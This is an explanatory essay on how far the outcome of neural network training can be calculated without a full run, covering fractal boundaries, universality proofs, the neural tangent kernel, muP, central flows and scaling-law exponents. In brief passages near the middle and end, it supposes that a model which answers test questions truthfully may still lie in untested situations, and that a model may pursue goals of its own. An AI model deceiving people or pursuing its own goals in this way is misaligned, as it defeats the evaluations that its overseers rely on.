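The boundary was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one with random batches and one with a single training example. So near the boundary, knowing the outcome at two very close pairs of learning rates is not enough to be sure of the outcome at a pair between them. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) found fractal-like boundaries in small transformers, the kind of network used in nearly all language models.

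This result concerns only the boundary, and elsewhere the outcome can vary smoothly. But the best learning rates often lie near the boundary, so builders can't always stay well away from it. Part of the boundary is also smooth, because when only the output layer learns, the problem becomes linear regression, which has an exact solution. Systems much simpler than a network can also have a fractal boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced one by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss.

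Larger models seem less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and found that the share of settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Those models are still tiny by current standards, but someone who saw only the fractal pictures might expect the opposite trend.

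Randomness enters training through the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its data. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed every other source of randomness, copied a network during training, and changed the copy very slightly. Early in training, changing a single weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. Networks halfway between the two solutions had a higher loss than either one, which showed that the solutions were different.

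This resembles chaos, but the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, and the same tiny change made later in training usually had no such effect. The two final networks also perform about equally well. As with the air in an office, averages can be predictable even when the details are not. Other researchers have found similar stability by training language models several times. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 runs and reports that scores on standard tests are largely stable across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

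### Gradient descent as a computer

A general shortcut would have to give the result of any training run, for any network and data. Computer scientists have good evidence that none exists. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can imitate every efficient learning algorithm. The proof uses a network whose starting parameters work like a computer's circuits. Each training example is an input, and the updates change the parameters as the algorithm would change its memory. The network is not much larger than the algorithm needs, and the imitation tolerates a little noise. A shortcut for all training runs would therefore have to work for all these algorithms, including ones with long calculations that nobody knows how to shorten.

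The result depends on the details of the update rule. Abbe and Sandon also proved that gradient descent on the full data, with a little noise, cannot learn some things that other algorithms learn easily. One is parity, which means determining whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Averaged over all the data, every wrong guess about the subset does equally well, so the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is right. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) showed that larger batches can regain the full power if the gradients are precise enough.

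*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) gives an earlier proof that bears more directly on prediction. When gradient descent runs repeatedly through a fixed list of examples, deciding whether the first weight ever becomes positive is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In the proof, a weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. A few chosen examples make the update rule carry out one logical operation, and a longer list makes it run a whole circuit. The method works for a network with a single hidden layer and for a much simpler model, the support vector machine.

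In the support vector machine, however, the weights also settle close to a single point that is easy to compute, and only their small movements around that point encode the hard problem. Similarly, *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that the path of the simplex method, a standard procedure for planning problems, can encode equally hard computations, although other algorithms solve the same problems quickly.

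These proofs, like those about molecules and the sign problem, concern the worst case. They use specially chosen starting parameters or data, whereas a developer starts from random numbers and uses text that people wrote. The proofs rule out a fast method that predicts every detail of every run, but they leave open whether ordinary runs are computationally irreducible.

### Data that no formula describes

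To set up the Schrödinger equation for a water molecule, a chemist needs the positions and charges of three nuclei and the number of electrons. The training run above takes 15 trillion tokens as input, or about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, and every token affects the gradient at some step. Simon and colleagues point out that anyone with the data can inspect each sample, yet the data as a whole have "defied simple characterization".

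In most languages, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Pictures and sounds have similar statistical patterns. But these patterns don't distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one, or a picture of a dog from one of a cat. Nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, so people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues think models may draw most of what they learn from a fairly small set of statistics. If so, a theory would need only those statistics, but nobody knows yet what they are.

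Simple data can produce complicated training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a small transformer on 16 random bits followed by 16 more, each of which was the parity of three of the first 16. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, each time because the network had found which three bits determined one of the outputs. The order in which it learned the outputs varied with the random seed. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned the whole task almost at once, so most of the training time had gone into finding those bits.

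### Rewards from outside the network

After training on text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. In the simplest version, a program lets the model try a task several times, gives each attempt a reward R, and moves the parameters in the direction of the average of

R∇ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to that attempt. Attempts that earned a reward become more likely. The update rule is still fully known, but the model now produces its own data, so the data change whenever the parameters do.

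Suppose a model solves a programming task once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. With 16 attempts per step, all 16 fail in about 98% of steps, and the update is then zero. The first success makes further successes more likely, which speeds up learning. How soon the model learns the task therefore depends partly on luck.

The reward also depends on something outside the network. A program that tests code gives the same result for the same code, so it can count as part of the governing equation, though someone still has to run it to get the result. A website, a human judge or another company's model has no known equation, and its response to the same input may change over time. Researchers can record and replay past responses, but they can't compute how a person would react to an answer the model has not yet given. There is little theory for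 this stage of training. Simon and colleagues list it among the settings to which theorists might one day extend their solvable models.

### From the loss to what a model can do

People want to know whether a model can write working code and whether it is honest, but the update rule has no variable for either. Even an exact solution to the equation would be a list of 70 billion numbers, which someone would have to translate into statements about behaviour.

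The loss is the most predictable result of training, because it follows a scaling law, a fitted power law in the model's size, data or compute. But what the model can do can change suddenly even as the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a correct answer takes 20 tokens, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 80%, the model gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time. This rises to about 12% at 90% per token, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%.

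Some apparent jumps therefore result from how researchers score performance, and a finer measurement can make them predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes *PassUntil*, a method that measures very low success rates, so researchers can see a small model improve at a task it almost always fails.

Other jumps happen inside the network. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned it, but at widely different points in training. The larger models learned it earlier on average.

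The ability appeared when the model learned certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns from just after the jump into the version saved just before it, the earlier version could do most of the task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models are close to the size at which an ability first appears, their scores fall into separate clusters depending on the seed, instead of spreading around an average.

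This is compatible with the stable averages across seeds. A broad test combines many skills, and a given model has clearly mastered or clearly not mastered most of them. Only a few are close to the threshold, and chance differences in those tend to cancel out. This averaging doesn't help someone who is worried about one particular dangerous ability.

### How well forecasts do

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance changed as the loss fell. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. The results also depended on choices that seem harmless. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured the loss on web pages,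 but worse when they measured it on computer code. Some of the irregularity may come from the measurements. Performance on BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but showed one in a set with a wider range of losses.

Two more recent papers report more success in predicting accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to the training budget, without using the loss, and finds that several popular benchmarks follow the fit. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy and losses so far. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families it had not seen. The network learned from many completed training runs, much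 as AlphaFold learned from measured structures, and it needs data from the early part of a new run to predict the rest.

Researchers have also tried to forecast when an ability will appear in a particular training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used early warning signs to do this in small artificial languages. To test for false alarms, the experiment included runs in which the ability could never appear. One simple sign gave no false alarms in ten such runs with ordinary languages, but it gave false alarms in all ten with a language designed to trigger it falsely. A combination of signs, chosen to match how the network performs the task, gave no false alarms in either case and ranked the times of emergence perfectly. But choosing these signs required knowing what the ability was and how a network would implement it.

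There is also evidence that the loss determines more than these failures suggest. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or hyperparameters. Given the differences between seeds, this probably holds better for broad scores than for single skills. A researcher could still use the relation between loss and ability for new models, but would first have to measure it on others.

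All these forecasts are for scores on tests with known answers. Honesty is harder to express mathematically, because people disagree about what counts as honest, and Simon and colleagues observe that functions with a human meaning resist mathematical description. They compare the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and their own mathematical theory to physics. Computation is a smaller obstacle. After training, asking the 70-billion-parameter model 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the training run. But someone has to choose the questions, and a model that answers all of them truthfully may still lie in a situation that nobody tested.

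## Neural network training: what can be calculated without a full run

For a few kinds of network, all much simpler than a language model, theorists can calculate the whole course of training with a formula. Some methods work for real language models, but they need measurements from smaller training runs, and theory only partly explains why they work.

### Deep linear networks

Training has an exact solution for the two-layer network ŷ = w₁w₂x and for some much larger networks. A deep linear network omits the nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, that normally follows each layer. It only multiplies its input by a series of matrices, so it can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has. Its training is still nonlinear because the loss contains products of parameters from different layers.

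*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), trained on squared error with a very small learning rate. It assumes the inputs vary equally and independently. The data then affect training only through the correlations between inputs and outputs, which a standard matrix decomposition splits into separate patterns, each with a strength s. In data about animals, a strong pattern might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one robins from canaries.

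For one pattern, let a be the strength of the connection from the input to the hidden layer, and b the strength from the hidden layer to the output. The network reproduces the pattern with strength u = ab, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent in very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab),

where one unit of time t is 1/η steps. By the product rule,

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u).

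If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The same equation describes a population that grows until it reaches a limit. Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1) exp(−2st)].

While u is tiny it grows in proportion to its own size, so for a long time the loss hardly changes. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. For three patterns that all start at u₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these times:

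| Strength s | Time to learn 10% | Time to learn 50% | Time to learn 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| 0.3 | 5.84 | 9.50 | 13.16 |

With η = 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps. When the network has learned 90% of the strongest pattern, it has learned 3% of the middle one and less than 1% of the weakest. It learns strong patterns first because a pattern's strength s multiplies the time in exp(−2st), whereas the starting value affects the learning time only logarithmically.

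Saxe and his co-authors checked the formula on 32 items whose features were related as in a family tree. Its predictions closely matched simulations of linear networks that started from small random parameters, although the derivation requires specially arranged starting parameters. A nonlinear network learned the same patterns in a similar way but somewhat later. They cautioned that this similarity probably depends on the task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to networks that replace negative numbers with zero, which it analyses by combining linear modules.

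This calculation is useful for explaining the long plateaus and sudden improvements that people also see in nonlinear networks. It doesn't save anyone a training run, because ordinary linear regression already gives the best linear fit. As a practical by-product, the same analysis showed which random starting parameters let very deep linear networks learn about as fast as shallow ones. These starting parameters also help gradients pass through deep nonlinear networks.

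### Infinitely wide networks

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. Large models have thousands, so 1/width is a natural candidate for a small parameter. The simplest theory of wide networks expands the network's output f(x) around its starting parameters θ₀ and keeps only the first term:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The output is now a linear function of the parameters, though still a complicated function of x. For training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, define the matrix

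Kᵢⱼ = ∇f₀(xᵢ)·∇f₀(xⱼ).

The neural tangent kernel is a matrix K whose entry K_ij measures how much a training step on example j changes the network's output for example i. With squared error and small steps, the list of errors r obeys dr/dt = −Kr, so the part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt).

Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that this approximation becomes exact as width goes to infinity, if the starting parameters are divided by the square root of the width, as they usually are. Each parameter then has to move only a negligible distance, because the tiny changes across so many units add up to a large change in the output. The kernel determines the full course of training and the function the network ends up with. Given the structure of the input data, theorists can also calculate the expected error on new examples.

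The calculation can also be large, since K has 10¹² entries for a million examples. But the main problem is that the kernel limit leaves out feature learning. In real networks, hidden units come to respond to useful properties of the data, while in the kernel limit they keep responding as they did at their random start. Simon and colleagues note that the theory therefore often overestimates how much data a network needs.

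In one experiment, researchers trained a small network of 200 hidden units to imitate another network with only three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the hidden units' weights barely moved, even though the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions used by the other network. Theorists call the first behaviour lazy and the second rich. The kernel theory covers only lazy training. It may still describe fine-tuning fairly well, in which developers train a finished language model a little further, since recent evidence suggests that the parameters stay close to the linear regime. Researchers also use the kernel to estimate which training examples influenced a given answer.

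### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Networks do learn features in another infinite-width limit. This limit requires the last layer's starting parameters to shrink in proportion to 1/width, so the rest of the network has to change more to produce the same output. Theorists turned it into a recipe called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which sets how the starting parameters and learning rate should change with width for each kind of layer.

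A small example shows why the layers need separate rules. In a network with one input x and n hidden units, the output is x times the sum of vᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the weight into hidden unit i and vᵢ is the weight out of it. In the standard setup, each uᵢ starts with a size of about 1 and each vᵢ with a size of about 1/√n. One training step changes vᵢ by θuᵢ, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate. This adds θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)x to the output, or about θnx. A learning rate that suits a width of 256 is therefore 16 times too large for a width of 4,096. Dividing every learning rate by 16 would fix the output layer, but layers without this problem, such as the one that encodes words, would then hardly learn. With the Adam optimiser, μP divides the learning rate by 16 for hidden and output layers and leaves it unchanged for the input layer.

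The best learning rate should then be the same at every width, so developers can find it with proxy runs, which are small training runs that stand in for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers made a proxy with about 40 million parameters by reducing the width from 4,096 to 256. They tried random combinations of settings on the proxy and used the best combination for the full model. The search took 7% as much computation as training the full model once.

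The resulting model did better on most tests than the published GPT-3 of the same size, and was comparable to one twice as large. Its loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Two other differences between these runs may have affected the comparison. The new run mistakenly encoded token positions differently, and only the tuned model used more precise arithmetic, which the researchers adopted because it kept diverging. A test on a translation model with 40 million parameters was better controlled. The researchers repeated each search 25 times with equal computing budgets, and the median translation score was 35.33 when they tuned a proxy and 35.00 when they tuned the model directly. Copying settings from a small model without μP made training diverge.

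This reduces the number of large runs needed. For BERT, an older language model, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a proxy with 13 million parameters, using about as much computation as one full run of the largest BERT. Trying them on that model would have taken 256 full runs. But μP determines only how settings should change with width. It does not give the best learning rate at any particular width, so the search is still necessary. It also does not cover settings that control overfitting, because these depend on the amount of data as well.

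The method is useful only if the proxy is wide enough for its best settings to match the large model's, yet its loss is still clearly worse, since otherwise there would be no reason to train the large model. Infinite width alone cannot explain why both conditions hold, and *Tensor Programs V* calls this a theoretical puzzle. Later work reviewed by Simon and colleagues suggests that the best settings are largely determined by a few properties of the weight matrices, and that these properties stabilize quickly as width grows.

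Theorists have since extended the approach to depth. Each layer's contribution can shrink as 1/depth or 1/√depth, and the two choices lead to different limits. Transformers trained in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more in practice.

Experiments have also cast doubt on the explanation for width. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions behind μP on language models of up to about a billion parameters. μP assumes that training updates align well with a layer's inputs at any width, while the weights align less well in wider layers. An update of a given relative size would then change a wider layer's output more, so μP makes updates smaller as width grows. In the experiments, these assumptions held only briefly at the start of training.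 After that, updates of the same relative size had about the same effect at every width.

Developers nevertheless find that settings transfer well, and Kosson and colleagues trace this mostly to weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is another hyperparameter. Weights eventually settle at a size where growth and decay balance, and the relative size of each update is proportional to √(ηλ). When a model becomes 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative updates become four times smaller, and the best learning rate no longer transfers well. Multiplying λ by 16 keeps the relative updates the same size, so the learning rate does transfer. In this account, μP mainly makes the first part of training gentler, and Kosson and colleagues found that a schedule that raises the learning rate more slowly at the start could largely replace it.

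The μP rule makes some large runs unnecessary, but partly for a different reason than the one that led to it. Many developers have adopted it. Several open language models were trained with variants of μP, and Meta used an internal method of this kind for Llama 4.

A simpler rule relates the learning rate to the batch size. With plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both and halving the number of steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. Theorists explain this by treating the random choice of batches as noise added to a smooth flow. For Adam, they derive a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. With such rules, developers don't have to search for a new learning rate each time they change the batch size.

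### Central flows

None of this gives the path a particular network takes through training. Once training reaches the edge of stability, the parameters oscillate along the sharpest directions of the loss, and their exact motion is very hard to analyze. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for an equation for the averaged path in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*.

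Suppose the parameters oscillate along one direction v, so that θ = θ̄ + xv, where θ̄ is the local average and x is the displacement from it, which keeps changing sign. Let S be the sharpness. Expanding the gradient around the average gives

∇L(θ) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSv + ½x²∇S(θ̄).

The middle term averages to zero, because x is positive as often as it is negative. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged path obeys

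dθ̄/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S].

The oscillations therefore push the network towards flatter regions. Averaging has also introduced a new unknown, σ², just as averaging the equations of a turbulent fluid does. But here Cohen and colleagues could supply the missing relation. They had observed that the sharpness stays near 2/η, so they required it to stay constant:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L) / |∇S|².

When several directions oscillate at once, a matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it. The resulting equation is called a central flow.

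Tests of the flow covered six kinds of network, including a small transformer, and used part of a standard image collection and a made-up sorting task. The flow and the real run started from the same parameters and generally stayed close together. In one image network trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second direction reached it about 700 steps later. The flow predicted the size of the oscillations in each direction and the smoothed loss, which is the loss on the averaged path plus the total variance of the oscillations divided by η. Nothing in the equation was fitted to the run it predicted, although the condition on the sharpness came from earlier observations.

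The match gets worse at large learning rates, after sudden spikes, and in networks that use operations with sharp corners, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It is also worse for the kind of loss language models use than for squared error. The original theory covered only training on the full dataset at every step. With random batches, it is unclear whether there is a single smooth path for the parameters to oscillate around.

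A central flow also takes more computing than the run it describes, because the program has to keep recalculating the sharpest directions and how they change. It is therefore useful for understanding training but not for replacing it. For example, the learning rate sets both how fast the network trains and how sharp a region it may enter, and the flow separates these two effects. Cohen and colleagues also switched off the push towards flat regions in the flow, which nobody can do in a real run. With RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, the network then moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and learned more slowly.

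Later work has filled some of the gaps. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then settles, which a central flow leaves out because it holds the sharpness at that limit. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives central flows for Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay). It also shows that central flows come from the same function as rod flow, a rival method that follows the midpoint and separation of successive steps. A central flow is the rod flow averaged over a longer time.

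### How scaling laws are fitted

Scaling laws work at the sizes that companies use, but they have the least theory behind them. To fit one, researchers train a series of models that differ in size, data or computing budget and measure the loss of each on text held out of training. For data, the usual form is

L(D) = E + A·D^(−α),

where D is the number of tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and A and α are constants. If E is known, the logarithm of L − E plotted against the logarithm of D is a straight line with slope −α. Researchers often find E by trying many values and keeping the one that gives the straightest line.

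Suppose three runs of the same network on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens end with losses of 3.50, 2.98 and 2.64. These numbers are invented, but the exponent is realistic for a small dataset. The first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.52 and the second by 0.34, which is 0.654 times as much. The exponent is therefore α = −log₁₀ 0.654 ≈ 0.18. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.654 times as much as the one before, the drops add up to 0.52/(1 − 0.654) = 1.50, and the loss approaches E = 3.50 − 1.50 = 2.00. The predicted loss is 2.42 at 10 billion tokens and 2.27 at 100 billion.

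The three small runs process a total of 1.11 billion tokens, about 1% of what the 100-billion-token run would need, so extrapolating can save much of the computation. But the prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss had been 2.66, the same calculation would give E = 2.15 and a loss of 2.34 at 100 billion tokens. An error of 0.02 in one measurement would thus shift the predicted loss by 0.07. The extrapolation also assumes that the network is large enough for data to remain the only limit.

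Kolmogorov derived his exponent of −5/3 and needed experiments only for the constant in front, but the exponent and constants of a neural scaling law all come from experiment. Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. The measured exponents do not look like simple fractions, so an argument as short as Kolmogorov's is unlikely to produce them.

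### Attempts to derive the exponent

The most successful attempt so far predicts the exponent for data from two properties of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, started from the idea that more data lets a model use words from further back. Two tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the strength of the correlation falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, random noise in such a correlation is about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn from tokens up to a distance n* at which the two are equal:

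n* ∝ D^(1/2β).

The second property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its final value as n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the distance n*, its loss above the floor is proportional to n*^(−γ), and

α = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives α = 0.185 ± 0.013. At these values, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and reduces the loss above the floor by 20%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted α is 0.141 ± 0.025. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small transformers on different amounts of each text. The exponents they measured agreed with the predictions, within statistical error, over nearly all of the range they fitted. The theory also predicts that the losses for different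 context lengths fall on one curve after rescaling, and they did.

The formula predicts how the loss depends on data from how it depends on context, but it does not yet save much training. There are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data. Several other kinds of model gave about the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, not the network. The formula also does not give the constants A and E, so it cannot predict a loss by itself.

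The tests covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. The theory applies only when the amount of data is the limiting factor, and it does not cover the exponents for model size and compute. If its main assumption fails, as Cagnetta and colleagues expect for shallow networks, a network will learn more slowly than the formula predicts.

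*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the regular decline in word frequencies, and derives how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text. From that it derives how the information in the text grows, and then the scaling law. The derivation shows which assumptions are enough to produce a power law, but it leaves the numerical values of the exponents to a later theory. Cagnetta and colleagues consider the paper's model of text highly stylised.

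In another 2026 study, Maissam Barkeshli and two co-authors trained networks on artificial sequences with no obvious power law, such as random walks on a graph, and the loss still followed a power law. This complicates any explanation that relies on power laws in the data. Properties of text may help produce the power law in the loss, but they cannot be the only cause. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress.

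### The case against a theory

Simon and colleagues present these results as the beginnings of a science they call learning mechanics, which would predict averages and other large-scale quantities of training from the update rule, as statistical mechanics does for gases. They include Jacot and Jeremy Cohen, who helped create the theories of the neural tangent kernel and central flows, so they are advocates as well as reviewers. Many of them believe what they call the discretisation hypothesis, that a real network approximates an infinitely large one, much as a grid approximates a continuous fluid, and that making the network bigger mainly reduces the error. Nobody has proved this hypothesis or stated it precisely. A general advantage of finite size that cannot be had in any other way could refute it.

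Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes that need explaining are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, that experiments are quick, and that other sciences also took decades. These points explain why a theory might take a long time to find, but they are not evidence that one exists. The cases in which a calculation has already matched a real network are stronger evidence.

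A more specific objection is that those networks are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of complete language models is far off, but argue that partial theories already help. They are right about μP and the batch-size rules, which reduce the number of large runs, and about scaling laws, which let developers choose between designs by training small models. But all these methods still require training the small models. Deep linear networks, the neural tangent kernel and central flows come closer to real derivations, but so far they have mostly explained behaviour already seen in experiments.

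Some critics think the field most needs a theory of data, since most of what a model learns comes from its training text. Simon and colleagues accept this but want a theory of training as well. Cagnetta and colleagues' result gives some support to the case for a theory of data, because two statistics of the text were enough to predict one exponent, though only for networks that learn quickly from the context available to them. Other critics care about how models behave, such as whether they pursue goals of their own, and doubt that anyone will ever learn this from equations for parameters. Simon and colleagues concede the most to these critics, because they rely on researchers who study the internal mechanisms of trained models to connect the equations to behaviour.

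The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that an AI working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expected breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. OpenAI's agents found their Navier-Stokes proof five months later, which makes that forecast seem less likely to hold. However, the agents had a precise statement to prove, whereas nobody has written down a statement whose proof would amount to a theory of deep learning. Choosing which quantities such a theory should predict is a large part of the work. Simon and colleagues also argue that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems, whoever finds it first.

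## Which physical cases neural network training resembles

An exact law can fail to give an answer because there is no closed formula, because the computation grows too fast, because chaos magnifies small errors, because the law contains numbers people have to measure, or because no general algorithm exists. The table shows which of these is the main difficulty in each physical case and in training.

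| Case | Known exactly | Main difficulty | What makes an easy regime | What replaces direct simulation | What people still measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | The Schrödinger equation | Computation grows exponentially with the number of electrons | One electron configuration dominates | Coupled cluster, density functionals, learned potentials | Whether a catalyst works, how tightly a drug binds |
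| QCD | The equations for quarks and gluons | Computation grows steeply as the grid gets finer, and exponentially for dense matter | High energy, where the coupling is small | Random sampling on a lattice | The coupling and the quark masses |
| Turbulence | The Navier-Stokes equations | Computation grows as Re³, and chaos limits forecasts of single eddies | Low Re, where friction keeps the flow smooth | Averaged models, large-eddy simulation, learned weather models | The constants in those models |
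| Proteins | The quantum laws behind the forces between atoms | Computation grows with the time a protein takes to fold | Small proteins that fold fast | AlphaFold for the final shape, BioEmu for the mix of shapes | Folding rates and pathways |
| General relativity | Einstein's field equations | No closed formula for two similar masses | Weak gravity around one nearly round mass | Expansions, and fast models fitted to simulations | The masses and spins of real objects |
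| Training | The update rule, the starting parameters and the data | Computation grows with the model and its data | Linear networks and lazy training | Scaling laws and small proxy runs, in part | The constants in scaling laws, and what the model can do |

The computation required grows exponentially in chemistry and in dense nuclear matter, and roughly as a power of size or accuracy in the other cases. The lack of a general algorithm is not the main obstacle in any of the six cases.

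### An argument from three premises

Neural network training seems to resemble QCD and turbulence rather than the solar-system tests of relativity. Training follows a known rule, but people most want to predict the result of a long run on text, and nobody has found a small parameter that makes this easy to calculate. The computation also grows with the size of the model and its data. A proton's mass and the flow behind a car have the same three properties, while Mercury's orbit has a very small parameter and can be calculated in a page of algebra.

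All six cases have a known rule, so having one does not distinguish training from the others. Training differs from Mercury's orbit in lacking a small parameter. A merger of two black holes lacks one too, but physicists can simulate it, partly because heavier black holes take no more computing than light ones. Of these three features, only the growth in required computing with scale distinguishes training from a merger.

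The blog post *Thoughts on learning mechanics* calls deep learning "the opposite of physics" because people knew its lowest-level law from the start. Physicists usually find a limiting case first, as they found Newton's second law before special relativity. The contrast with Newton is fair, but chemists have also known their lowest-level law since the 1920s. Deep learning's known law is also incomplete when a model learns from the reactions of people or websites, because no known equation describes those reactions.

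Training a neural network takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling both quadruples the computation. Doubling the Reynolds number multiplies the work of a direct simulation of turbulent flow by eight. Both figures apply to particular methods, and neither has been proved to be the minimum.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) goes further and argues that training probably has no shortcut, comparing it to Rule 110. It cites a proof that recurrent networks can be unpredictable, and adds that nobody has an analytical model that skips the training steps. The lack of such a model is weak evidence, since nobody had a fast way to predict protein structures until 2020. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) proves that if any algorithm can find good weights for a classification task,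 plain gradient descent can find the same weights in an extended version of the network. But like the earlier universality proofs, this one needs a specially built network.

Some evidence points the other way. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with quite different designs that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They also report that the internal representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve, although this depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* takes such agreement as a sign that the complexity of training is reducible. The agreement does suggest that many details of the rule don't affect the result, which would help a theorist but doesn't provide a faster way to calculate that result.

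### Whether large width is a small parameter

The premise most open to challenge is that training has no small parameter, because large networks are very wide. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) expands in the ratio of depth to width,

r = L/n,

where L is the number of layers and n the number of units in each. At r = 0 the units do not interact, and the network behaves as if it were shallow. When r is small but not zero, the first correction gives an accurate account of the trained network. When r is large, the expansion fails, and the network is also too deep to train well. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) points out an odd consequence. A network of finite width has fewer parameters than an infinite one, yet its theory is more complicated, because the interactions come back.

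GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its depth-to-width ratio is about 0.008. This is close to 1/137, the constant whose small size makes electromagnetism so easy to calculate. *The edge of chaos* (2021) predicts that most practical networks lie in the range where the expansion works. On this basis alone, training would resemble Mercury's orbit, where such an expansion also works.

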